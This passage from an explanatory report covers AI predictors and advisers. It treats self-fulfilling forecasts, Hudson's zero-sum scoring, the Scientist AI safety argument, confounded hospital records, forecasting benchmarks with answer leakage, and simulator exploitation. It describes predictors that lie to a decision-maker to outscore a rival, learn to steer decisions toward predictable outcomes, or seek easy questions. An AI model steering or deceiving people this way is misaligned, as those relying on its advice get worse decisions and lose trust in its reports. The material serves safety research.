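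The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities. In an invented example where one doesn't, the other can gain by lying to a doctor who averages their forecasts. Hudson shows that averaging is also safe with two fully informed predictors and a decision-maker whose preferences satisfy a standard axiom. Suppose both predictors know that A helps 50% of patients, but only one knows that B helps 25%, while the other believes 40%. If both report what they believe, the doctor chooses A and they tie. If the better-informed predictor claims that A helps only 10%, the averages are 30% for A and 32.5% for B, so the doctor chooses B. The better-informed predictor then wins by 0.05, because it forecast B more accurately. An optimistic doctor would still choose A here, since she would believe the other predictor's 50% for A.

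Hudson leaves differences in information to future theoretical work, but considers them less worrying when both predictors are part of one model.

The options also have to be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to choose for lunch without specifying the meal. A predictor could influence him to order something cheap by predicting that he won't enjoy the food. In a hospital, "treatment B" could similarly leave the dose unspecified. More detail means more options, but Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search them by repeatedly dividing the set in half. For the 2²⁴ possible two-year treatment plans, this takes 24 comparisons instead of nearly 17 million. The theorem guarantees honest forecasts only for the plan the decision-maker picks. It doesn't explain how the predictors could have learned the results of plans nobody has tried.

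Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favored actions with higher expected value. Hudson deliberately included the forecasts' effect on the decision in the predictors' training signal, which rewards steering. With no remedy, the model became the most accurate about the action the decision-maker took, because it steered the decision-maker toward predictable actions. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's gains leveled off early. With zero-sum training, both measures of accuracy improved and the decision-maker's gains kept rising.

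In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. One method removed the training signal that passed through the decision, which resembles training on historical data. Another scored the model against an exact copy of itself and had nearly the same effect. The most effective method used dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, to get two different forecasts from the same model and make them compete. This removed the steering faster and led to better decisions. Hudson speculates that this may be because the decision-maker tried a wider range of actions.

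The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two predictors or pretrained the model on historical data, but every test used the same kind of small artificial world. If the results carried over to real advice, developers could train forecasters on what happened after people read their forecasts, and the case for withholding feedback would be much weaker. This would help only with forecasts of measurable outcomes, and not with a chatbot that learns from users' approval.

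### Training a predictor on a fixed body of evidence

The Scientist AI is the most ambitious attempt to train a system that has no stake in the consequences of its answers. Bengio and others presented the design in February 2025. Bengio and colleagues published a detailed safety argument for its central component, the predictor, in July 2026. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, summarizes that argument for general readers in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

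Bengio and colleagues think that withholding feedback is not enough, because a model can also learn steering from the human writing it imitates. That writing contains flattery, deception and self-interest, which the model may reproduce. The researchers therefore want to change how the training data represent what people write.

Their dataset would contain two kinds of record. The first states a fact, which must be a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven result. The second covers almost everything else, and states that someone said something, with the source, place and date. One of their examples records that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, which is a true record of a false claim. In the hospital's files, a laboratory reading would be a fact, while a note that a patient "did well on B" would be a statement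 by a particular doctor.

The predictor must also estimate the probability that each recorded claim is true. Bengio and colleagues expect this to favor facts over imitation, because a single fact can explain what many people wrote in different contexts. A user could then ask whether B works instead of what a doctor would say about B. This requires the factual form of a question to keep its meaning in fields where nearly all the records are claims, which they treat as an assumption that any real system would have to test.

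The training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that someone should hold after combining prior beliefs with the evidence. Suppose there are only two theories about treatment B, that it helps 70% of patients or 50%, and both seem equally likely at first. After 8 of 10 patients recover, Bayes' rule gives the 70% theory a probability of 84%, and the chance that the next patient recovers is about 67%. The prior and the data determine that number, so it doesn't depend on whether doctors will like it or what they will do with it. The Scientist AI would do the same with a vast range of causal theories, giving shorter ones a higher prior probability. Nobody can compute this exactly, so a neural network would approximate it, with a training loss that is zero only if all its answers match the Bayesian ones.

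A further rule is that the training process may not reward, rank or select a version of the predictor because of the consequences of using that version, whether those consequences are real, predicted or merely desired. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by measuring their errors after deployment, which rules out live tests like the earlier one of two bank forecasters. They would have to compare versions on fixed data instead.

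The rule still allows the system to learn from new events. Observations made after deployment may not enter the current training run, but they can be added to the larger dataset of a later run as ordinary records in the same format. The treatment adviser's next version could therefore learn that the adviser had recommended B, that a doctor had prescribed it and that the patient had recovered. It would have to explain that record like any other and would receive no reward for having caused the recovery. A ban on all advice feedback would exclude such records entirely, whereas Bengio and colleagues exclude only their use as a score, so much of their design's disadvantage in data is that the system gets the records later.

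Records of this kind could still mislead a predictor that ignored its own influence. Bengio and colleagues therefore require it to treat a published prediction as an intervention, an action that can change later events but not earlier ones. It must be able to predict what would happen to the bank if the forecaster announced 10%, and what would happen at 90%. The surrounding code (the scaffold) then searches for an announcement that would remain accurate after people had read it.

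In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, 10%, 60% and 90% all qualify. Choosing 10% over 90% is still steering, but the scaffold must choose by an explicit rule that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues suggest preferring the candidate with the lowest predicted harm.

The scaffold also contains a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. This makes the system less useful, and it assumes that withholding an answer is safe. That isn't always true in a hospital, where a patient may suffer if the doctor gets no advice. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

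### What the safety theorem assumes

Removing the reward for harmful steering doesn't guarantee that training will never produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The theorem in the July paper is about this risk. Bengio and colleagues divide all possible predictors into bands, so that those in the same band have about the same training loss. They then prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

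R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. For example, if R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. The proof takes only a few lines once we assume a finite C exists, so the result is only as reassuring as the reasons for thinking R and C are small.

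Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because the harms they have in mind require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors in a band would make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real mistakes can have a common cause. For example, a predictor that underestimates the danger of encouraging vulnerable people could make thousands of these mistakes. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare and training not to favor it.

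C should be small because no training signal favors the dangerous predictors. Bengio and colleagues formalize this with a symmetry they call consequence-invariance. If future events can be relabeled without changing the past or any prior probability, training must treat a predictor and its relabeled version alike.

Their example is a number that starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. Any forecast between 25% and 75% for a step to the right becomes the true probability once published, so a perfectly accurate forecaster could push the number in either direction. Left and right are equally likely beforehand, and a predictor that respects this symmetry must push as hard to the left at +3 as it pushes to the right at −3, so it can't drive the number toward +5 from both sides of zero. It could still drive the number back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio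 and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist. They also say the condition is difficult to test from a system's behavior, and its exact relation to the plain ban on rewarding consequences is still an open question.

Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors with similar training losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The safety case also assumes that the Bayesian answers would be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use. Even if the risk from each answer is acceptable, the total risk from many answers could be too high.

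The most important gaps for an adviser concern data. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting documents into facts and claims must achieve, but they have no finished algorithm for it. Their theorem also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the hospital's records contain few elderly patients on B, for example, the adviser may be wrong about them without having any hidden aim. The theorem also excludes deliberate misuse, agents built around the predictor, and interactions between several predictors.

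The design would also require more training, because the predictor would not start from an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting one only as an experiment to compare the two approaches. The July paper reports no experiments, but it cites a 2022 method for learning causal structure as an early implementation of a Bayesian training target.

LawZero says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the honesty that makes the predictor useful also makes deception unlikely. That may be true within the design, but it doesn't show that the predictor would be as accurate as a competitor that learns directly from the results of its advice.

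### Cases missing from the training data

Rubi and Johannes object that when a predictor is trained only on historical records, the data contain no case in which its own answer changed the outcome. Several ways of answering therefore fit the data equally well, and training does not determine which one the predictor will use when its answers do affect the outcome.

In the earlier bank example, suppose that 20% of the banks in the old records suffered a run and that nobody had published forecasts about them. The predictor might have learned to report the chance of a run in a world without its forecast, a probability that will still be correct after publication, or whatever will get the best score. All three methods give 20% on the old records. Once customers read the forecasts, the first still gives 20%, the second gives 50%, and the third gives 0% or 100%.

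Rubi and Johannes see some reason for optimism about the third method. To maximize its score, a predictor must first estimate the probabilities and then calculate which report would score highest. On historical data the second step doesn't improve the score, so training may favor the simpler policy of reporting the estimate. Such a predictor wouldn't search for the highest-scoring self-fulfilling forecast, but the forecast it gives could still be self-fulfilling.

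The records also leave open whether the predictor treats each answer separately or has learned to maximize its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive. In the second case, it would gain by getting people to ask many easy questions. Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle that ignores every effect of its answers would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they do not know how to make it more likely.

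This objection applies less to the counterfactual oracle, because its training cases are a random sample of the questions people really ask, and it learns to answer as if nobody will read the answer, even when somebody probably will. A predictor trained only on old records, as the Scientist AI would be at first, has no training cases drawn from the questions people ask it.

Bengio and colleagues briefly suggest answering this objection by deliberately creating toy situations in which a published prediction can affect its own outcome, and adding the results to the dataset. The predictor would then have evidence of how its predictions affect outcomes, without being rewarded for affecting them. This addresses the objection directly, because the data would no longer fit a predictor that ignores its own influence. However, someone would have to run these experiments by publishing predictions to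 people or programs that respond and recording what happens.

They also argue that their target defines a correct answer even for questions about the predictor's own effects, so wrong answers to those questions count as errors that training can reduce. But they assume without proof that, with enough training, the network will approach that target on the questions people ask after deployment. The network may learn from a toy market with a few simulated traders that forecasts can move prices, but it would still have to work out from other evidence how a hospital's doctors respond to a recommendation they have never seen.

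## What a system can and cannot learn from records and resolved forecasts

Premise 3 is that records alone do not show what effect advice would have, though they can still show a good deal about what will happen. A hospital with 2,000 old files can predict fairly well how its next patients will do, as long as its doctors keep choosing treatments as before. But advice is meant to change those choices, so an adviser has to predict the results of choices the doctors did not make, and even accurate records of past choices can lead to wrong predictions.

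### Records that favor the worse treatment

In a new example with invented numbers, A is the better treatment. The hospital has treated 1,000 mild cases and 1,000 severe ones, and its doctors gave A mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Recovered on A | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Severe | 540 of 900 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| All | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

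Treatment A did better in both groups, but B looks far better overall because nine in ten patients on B had mild cases, and patients with mild cases usually recover on either treatment. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The overall percentages measure how often patients recover when doctors choose the treatment, not how often they would recover if everyone received the same one. If all we know about a patient is that a doctor chose A, the chance of recovery is 63.5%. But if the hospital gave A to everyone, 77.5% would recover, which is the average of 95% and 60%. If it gave B to everyone, 70% would. An adviser that trusted the 86% and persuaded every doctor to switch to B would expect 1,720 recoveries among the next 2,000 patients. It would get 1,400, which is 95 fewer than the doctors achieved without it.

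If the files record severity, the adviser can avoid this mistake by comparing the treatments within each severity group. Without that information, even two million files would give the same 63.5% and 86%, and the smaller margin of error would only make the adviser more certain of the wrong answer. Severity is a confounder, meaning it influences both the choice of treatment and the result. Doctors also respond to things they never write down, such as how frail a patient looks, so a developer can rarely be sure that the files contain every confounder.

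Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets A, both treatments get about the same share of severe cases and frail patients, whether or not anybody recorded those facts. On average, 77.5% of patients in such a trial would recover on A and 70% on B. With 300 patients on each treatment, A would have the higher recovery rate in about 98 of 100 trials, so a trial of 600 patients would be more useful than two million files.

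An advice-only system may learn from such trials, but somebody else has to pay for them and give half the patients the treatment that turns out to be worse. A trial of treatments also doesn't show how many doctors would follow a recommendation of treatment A, and neither do records from before the adviser was introduced. The direct way to find out would be to show the recommendation to a random half of the doctors and train on the results, but those results would be advice feedback.

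### Reweighting old decisions

When the files do contain the relevant facts, the standard repair is importance weighting. It estimates how well a new policy would have done by counting some of the old records more heavily than others:

estimated value = average of result × (new policy's probability of the recorded decision ÷ old policy's probability of it).

In the hospital example, the result is 1 if the patient recovered and 0 if not. The old policy is the doctors' usual practice, and its probability is how often they made the recorded decision for that kind of patient. The new policy is the rule under study. Each record's weight is the probability of the recorded decision under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

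Suppose the new policy is to give everyone A. The doctors gave A to 10% of mild patients, so each mild patient on A gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. They gave A to 90% of severe patients, so each severe patient on A gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. Patients on B get a weight of zero because the new policy gives no one B. The weighted recoveries come to 950 among mild patients and 600 among severe ones. Dividing their sum by all 2,000 patients gives the correct recovery rate for the new policy, 77.5%, without a trial.

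The method depends on knowing the old probabilities. If the files omit severity, the doctors seem to have given A to half of all patients regardless of condition. Every patient on A then gets a weight of 2, and the estimate is the same misleading 63.5% as before.

Rare decisions cause a different problem. If doctors chose a third treatment, C, for 1% of patients, each of those patients can get a weight of up to 100. A set of 1,000 files would include about ten such patients, and one more recovery among them would raise the estimate for giving everyone C by ten percentage points. If the doctors never chose C, reweighting cannot produce an estimate, because the formula would require dividing by zero.

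Few records match a long plan in full, because the probabilities of its individual decisions multiply. If doctors made ten independent fifty-fifty decisions between A and B, only 1 record in 1,024 would match a given ten-step plan. For a two-year plan with 24 such decisions, only 1 in nearly 17 million would match. A hospital with 100,000 complete two-year files would probably not have a match.

Real doctors don't choose treatments by coin toss each month, so plans that resemble their habits will match many more files. This makes records most useful for judging small changes to current practice. A policy that gave A to 20% of mild patients instead of 10%, and treated severe patients as before, would involve no weight above 2. Developers can also combine pieces of different files if they assume that only the most recent treatments affect a patient's condition. That assumption amounts to a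 simple simulator of the patient, and the advice is only as reliable as the assumption.

### When a model takes its own output for evidence

A model trained on other people's decisions can make a further mistake once it starts making its own. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show what the expert opened and found, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

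In these records, every opened box contains the prize. A model that only observes can therefore correctly predict a prize as soon as the expert chooses a box. If the model has to choose, it picks a box at random because it has no information about where the prize is. But it then treats its own pick as if the expert had made it, so it predicts success with certainty when the true chance is one half.

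The treatment adviser could make the same mistake. Nine in ten patients on A were severe cases, so a doctor's choice of A is good evidence that a patient is severely ill. Suppose the adviser doesn't know how ill a patient is and writes "A" for the first month of a two-year plan. If it then reads its own draft as it would read a doctor's notes, it will raise its probability that the patient is severely ill from 50% to 90%, and plan the remaining months for a severe illness that nobody has diagnosed.

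Ortega and colleagues solve this by treating the model's own choices as interventions, as the Scientist AI must treat its published predictions. Choosing a box doesn't move the prize, so the chance that the box contains it remains one half. This method requires knowing what causes what, because if choosing a box did determine where the prize was, the model would be right to predict that the prize was in the box it chose.

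Ortega and colleagues distinguish this problem from confounding in the records, because the false evidence comes from the model itself. The problem disappears if the model can see everything the expert saw. Otherwise, they write, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects". A system that gets no feedback on its advice can avoid the false inference, but its training never includes the effects that would show which box had the prize.

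### What a system gains by choosing its data

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that a system that can act will also learn more from each example, because it can choose the examples. In the hospital, treating another hundred severe patients with B would double the evidence about how such patients do on it, while treating another thousand with A would add little to the existing records.

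Branwen cites a theoretical result about active learning, in which a system picks the examples it will learn from. On a toy problem, active learning reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Suppose, for example, that each patient has a severity score between 0 and 1, that patients need A if their score is above some unknown cutoff, and that one test shows for certain whether a patient needs A. If patients arrive at random, finding the cutoff to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 patients, because some of their scores have to fall that close to it. A system that can choose its patients would need about ten, because it could start with a patient at 0.5, see which half contains the cutoff, and halve the range again with each new patient.

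This works because every answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities. Now suppose A harms only patients whose scores fall in a narrow band, one thousandth of the full range. Until a test falls inside the band, every answer is the same and gives almost no information about where to test next. Finding the band takes on the order of 1,000 tests, even for a system that can choose them.

Choice also helps much less when the unknown is a rate. Each severe patient on B is like the toss of a biased coin, and halving the margin of error takes four times as many patients, no matter who selects them. Most questions about treatments are more like estimating a rate than finding a sharp cutoff. For experiments of this kind, Branwen says that concentrating on the options that are hardest to estimate can bring gains of 50% or more over an even split.

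The advantage of learning by acting is larger when success takes a long sequence of correct steps. Branwen's example is a robot arm that has to grip an object. A dataset of random movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that only studied the dataset would have nothing to imitate. A robot can try its best guess, see how close it came and try again.

Records of expert behavior also have gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes. Branwen notes that Go programs trained only on human games can have serious difficulty with certain lines of play so bad that no human in the data would try them. Similarly, an adviser trained on competent doctors' files might learn little about how to help a patient after a disastrous choice of treatment.

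An oracle can recover some of this advantage by suggesting experiments for people to run. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments, so scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning. The search will be slower, because people must agree to run each experiment and report the result before the next step. A strict ban on advice feedback would exclude these results because they followed from the oracle's own suggestions, but the later rule for the Scientist AI would allow them.

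### Forecasts that resolve by themselves

The best evidence against premise 3 comes from forecasts of public events, such as elections and price changes, which supply many passive outcomes. Since 2025, several groups have used such outcomes to train language models.

Researchers take a question that has already resolved, give the model only information from before an earlier date, and ask for the probability that the event will happen. The reward depends on the squared error, as it did for the bank forecaster. The average squared error over many questions is called the Brier score, and lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

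In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, and 100,000 automatically generated questions. They used each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass the model could have used what it had already learned about later events. They then tested it on 1,265 new questions, where lower scores are better. Combining seven answers from the trained model gave a score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. Polymarket's prices, which reflect the judgment of human bettors, scored 0.151.

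Betting sites have a limited supply of questions, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated their own from the news in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025). They started with about 248,000 articles, had one language model write questions and another filter them, and kept about 52,000 questions. On a test of 302 questions, their 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than a 120-billion-parameter model. They didn't compare it with human forecasters. A related model kept improving as they gave it more of the questions, up to the largest number they tried.

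These models were given their news, but newer ones learn to search for it. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates before the event resolved, which produced 3,965 exercises. The trained model's favored outcome was correct 50.5% of the time on later events, up from 41.6%.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model the researchers trained on 2,113 questions finished ahead of every leading model they tested. It scored 0.254 on 265 new questions, where lower is better, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The test was hard because the researchers picked questions on which the market was still undecided and hid the market price from the models. But the market price scored 0.189, so better forecasts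 were possible. The clearest benefit of training was that the model's stated confidence matched its results better.

None of these experiments shows a trained model beating the human crowd. Commercial forecasting systems have since come closer. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that humans still outperformed AI models and projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on its own questions, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

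On September 5, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. The developer of the winning system had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

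The humans who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and its questions resolve within four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with a competing AI forecasting company, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches. The cup also doesn't test a system trained without any advice feedback, since the AI entrants use general-purpose language models that their makers have trained in many other ways. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a broad version of premise 3, because developers could find out how good the forecasts were without anyone following the systems' advice.

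### When the answer leaks into the question

Hindustan Times notes that developers can rerun their systems on snapshots of the past as often as they like and learn from the mistakes. This is much faster than waiting for new events, but it works only if the system has no information about what happened.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the answer can leak. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returns results about American politics, although the date acquired that association only in 2021. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. Suppose a test compiled in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the question can have an answer by 2025 only if she died first. The paper estimates that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published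 test, and 10% in another, had this kind of flaw.

The answer may also have been in a model's original training data. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) describes a check that gave two GPT-6 models only a Polymarket question, its event and its end date. For most questions in the test period, the models reported the outcome as already known, and about 98% of those answers were correct. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore information from after a certain date doesn't reliably work, because models cannot identify which of their information is too recent.

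Even a faint memory of the outcome can inflate a model's score. Suppose that, without any such memory, a model would give 40% to an event that did happen, for a squared error of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, moving a forecast halfway to the truth removes three quarters of its squared error.

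The usual check for leakage is also unreliable. It compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data end, and treats better scores on the earlier events as a sign of leakage. But a model also has fresher background knowledge about events close to that date, so it can score better on them without leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their training data ended, and four of them still scored better on the earlier events. Measuring leakage requires an outside reference, such as a comparable model whose training data end too early to contain the answers.

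Leakage affects training as well as testing. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues had selected contained the text of the answer, and a model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training on questions that are still open and giving the reward once they resolve, but this limits the speed of training to the speed at which questions resolve.

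Avoiding leakage also limits how far ahead a system can learn to forecast, because the training questions have to resolve after the model's knowledge ends. Afifi and colleagues used forecasts made 7 to 90 days before the outcome, and Ye and colleagues drew theirs from a seven-month period. To train on two-year forecasts with known outcomes, a developer would need a model whose knowledge ended at least two years ago, or would have to wait for the outcomes. An adviser that makes two-year plans would therefore get the least help from this kind of training.

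### Why most advice never resolves

Some decisions require only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. A doctor choosing between treatments A and B needs a forecast for each, and no one can check the forecast for the treatment not chosen.

Training on resolved forecasts can lead a system to give bad advice. Suppose the makers of the treatment adviser train it on questions of the form "If the doctor gives this patient A, will the patient recover?" They score a forecast only when the doctor gave the treatment in question, and the adviser can't see how ill the patient is. It gets the best score by answering 63.5% for A and 86% for B. Both forecasts are accurate for the patients whom doctors choose to treat that way, but an adviser that compares them will recommend B, the worse treatment.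 More training would only make it more consistent in this error. Hudson's joint scoring rules can reduce the incentive to misreport a forecast, but they don't reveal what would have happened to a patient on the other treatment.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives a political example. Someone asks in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The right answer may be yes only because a bad economy in 2026 would help the Democrats win and then continue. The forecast can therefore be accurate without showing whether a Democratic victory would harm the economy. The earlier state of the economy is a confounder, like severity in the hospital example.

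There is some evidence that skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't fully carry over to conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on both about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions. The models have improved since, and the institute's researchers expected gradual improvement on conditional questions too, but they would not guess how good current systems were. A new test was still in preparation.

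One proposal is to ask an AI system for forecasts under many combinations of circumstances, then compare forecasts for cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances would give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human forecaster but not for a machine. The method is a larger version of comparing treatments separately for mild and severe cases, and it fails in the same way if an important circumstance is left out. At least one company tries something like it, but there are no studies of how well it works.

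Checking such forecasts requires observing the outcomes of both choices. The institute's researchers use Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilizations, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. The missing outcomes then come from a simulator, so the results apply to real policy only if the game is similar enough to reality.

Training on resolved forecasts may still make an adviser better. A model that has learned how quickly courts rule or how often large projects run late will probably give better advice about both. Records are also more useful when people were assigned to different options at random, as in a medical trial, because the records then contain a fair comparison. But premise 3 holds for advice that would change what people do in ways nobody has tried or randomly assigned. How often advice does this varies greatly between fields,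 which are listed here from the most feedback available without acting to the least.

| Field | Feedback that arrives without anyone following the advice | Usual delay | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs and code | A program checks the proof or runs the tests | Seconds to hours | Whether the result is useful to anyone |
| Weather | The weather, every day | Hours to days | Little, though forecasts become random about 15 days ahead |
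| Public events | Election results, prices, court rulings | Days to months in current training sets | What would have followed from a different decision |
| Medicine | Recoveries under doctors' own choices, and published trials | Weeks to years | Untested treatments and long plans, and how doctors respond to advice |
| Institutional policy | Results at the few institutions that chose a similar policy | Years | Most effects of a new policy, since each institution can follow only one at a time |

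## How errors in a simulator become errors in advice

When records don't show what a plan would do, the makers of an adviser can try the plan in a simulator. According to premise 4, a longer plan needs a more accurate simulator, because small errors at each step can add up. A theorem from reinforcement learning gives an upper bound on how fast these errors can add up.

### How the error grows with the number of steps

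The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far apart a plan's value in a simulator and its value in reality can be. If each simulated step is wrong with probability at most e, and each step is worth between 0 and 1, the two values of an H-step plan can differ by up to about eH²/2.

Suppose the two-year treatment plan scores one point for each month the patient is well. A patient who is well now has a 95% chance of being well next month, but only a 94% chance in the simulator, so the error e for that step is 1%. After t months, the simulated patient's history differs from the real one with probability at most te, and once they differ, the simulator may be wrong about every month from then on. Adding up te over the plan's H months shows that the error in the predicted score is at most eH(H − 1)/2, which is close to eH²/2 when H is large.

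*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) has a 4 where this formula has a 2, because its measure of error counts misplaced probability twice. The paper also shows that the formula overstates the error for long plans, because the share of simulated histories it counts as wrong can exceed 100%. The corrected limit is H − (1 − (1 − e)^H)/e. The table expresses both limits as a share of the plan's maximum value.

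| Steps in the plan | Simple limit, e = 1% | Corrected limit, e = 1% | Step error that keeps the simple limit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 1% |
| 24 (monthly for two years) | 12% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 50% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 730 (daily for two years) | 365% | 86% | 0.014% |

The last column is 0.1/H, so a plan with ten times as many steps needs a simulator that is ten times as accurate at each step. If the simulator doesn't improve, the total error can grow a hundredfold. The plan's maximum value grows tenfold, so the error as a share of that value can grow only tenfold.

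These are worst cases. Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches the corrected limit. In a hospital version of it, every healthy patient stays healthy in reality, but in the simulator one in a hundred relapses each month and never recovers. The simulator then predicts 21.4 healthy months out of 24. If simulated relapses lasted only a month, it would predict about 23.8, and the misjudged share would stay near 1% however long the plan was. Premise 4 is therefore strong for decisions with lasting effects, but weak for a series of decisions that each start almost afresh, such as how much bread a shop should order each morning.

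The error can be a larger share when a plan is judged only by its final result. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, study software agents that have to choose between candidate programs without running them. They show that the error can reach H × e when only the end of a process counts. For the two-year plan at e = 1%, that is 24%.

The lemma also requires e to hold for every situation and every decision, whereas developers can usually measure only the average error on their records. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version that starts from this average and adds a term for the difference between the plan and the policy that produced the data. A simulator built from hospital files may therefore have a very low average error on those files and still be reliable only for plans that resemble the doctors' habits.

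### Why searching for the best plan makes it worse

The lemma applies to a plan already chosen, but an adviser uses the simulator to choose. Suppose every estimate may be off by up to 5 points out of 100. A plan worth 71 may then be rated 76 while the best plan, worth 80, is rated 75, so the adviser picks the worse one. Lobel and Parr show that the top-rated plan can be worse than the best plan by up to twice the error in the estimates. Lee and colleagues add that the best plan is still rated highest if it leads by more than twice the error, so a rough simulator is good enough for choices that aren't close.

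The plan that scores highest in a large search will also look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 plans would each give patients 15 healthy months, and the simulator's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one month. On average, the highest estimate will be about 3.2 standard deviations too high, so the winning plan will seem to give 18.2 months. With a million plans, it would seem to give 19.9.

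If the plans are equally good, letting noise decide between them does no harm, though the hospital will get worse results than it expected. If the plans differ, the noise can hide the better ones, and searching more is an inefficient way to compensate. In an idealized model, Lee and colleagues compare a judge that picks the better of two programs 61.5% of the time with one that does so 79.4% of the time. The weaker judge needs 907 candidates to match what the stronger one achieves with 8.

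The error from random noise grows slowly with the size of the search, but real simulators also have systematic faults, which a search can find and return to. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, call this simulator exploitation. They point out that a simulator may be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that a policy can learn to reach repeatedly.

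In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers rebuilt learned simulators of a walking robot and used reinforcement learning inside them to train policies for controlling it. The simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training. In the simulators with a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes outside the learned simulators.

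The cause was that none of the 10,000 recorded rows of data contained a fall, so the simulators had no examples to learn from. Even when given the true history of the robot's movements, they predicted at most 12% of real falls a fifth of a second ahead. The failed policies also produced states and commands that were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a reference policy.

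Hospital files can have the same gap. Suppose switching between A and B every month damages the liver, so doctors never do it. No file records the damage, and a simulator built from the files may predict no harm from it. If each drug also works best in its first month, a search over all 2²⁴ plans will probably recommend switching every month. Tests on held-back files wouldn't reveal the error, because those files come from the same doctors and contain no monthly switching either.

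### Learning by copying and learning by interaction

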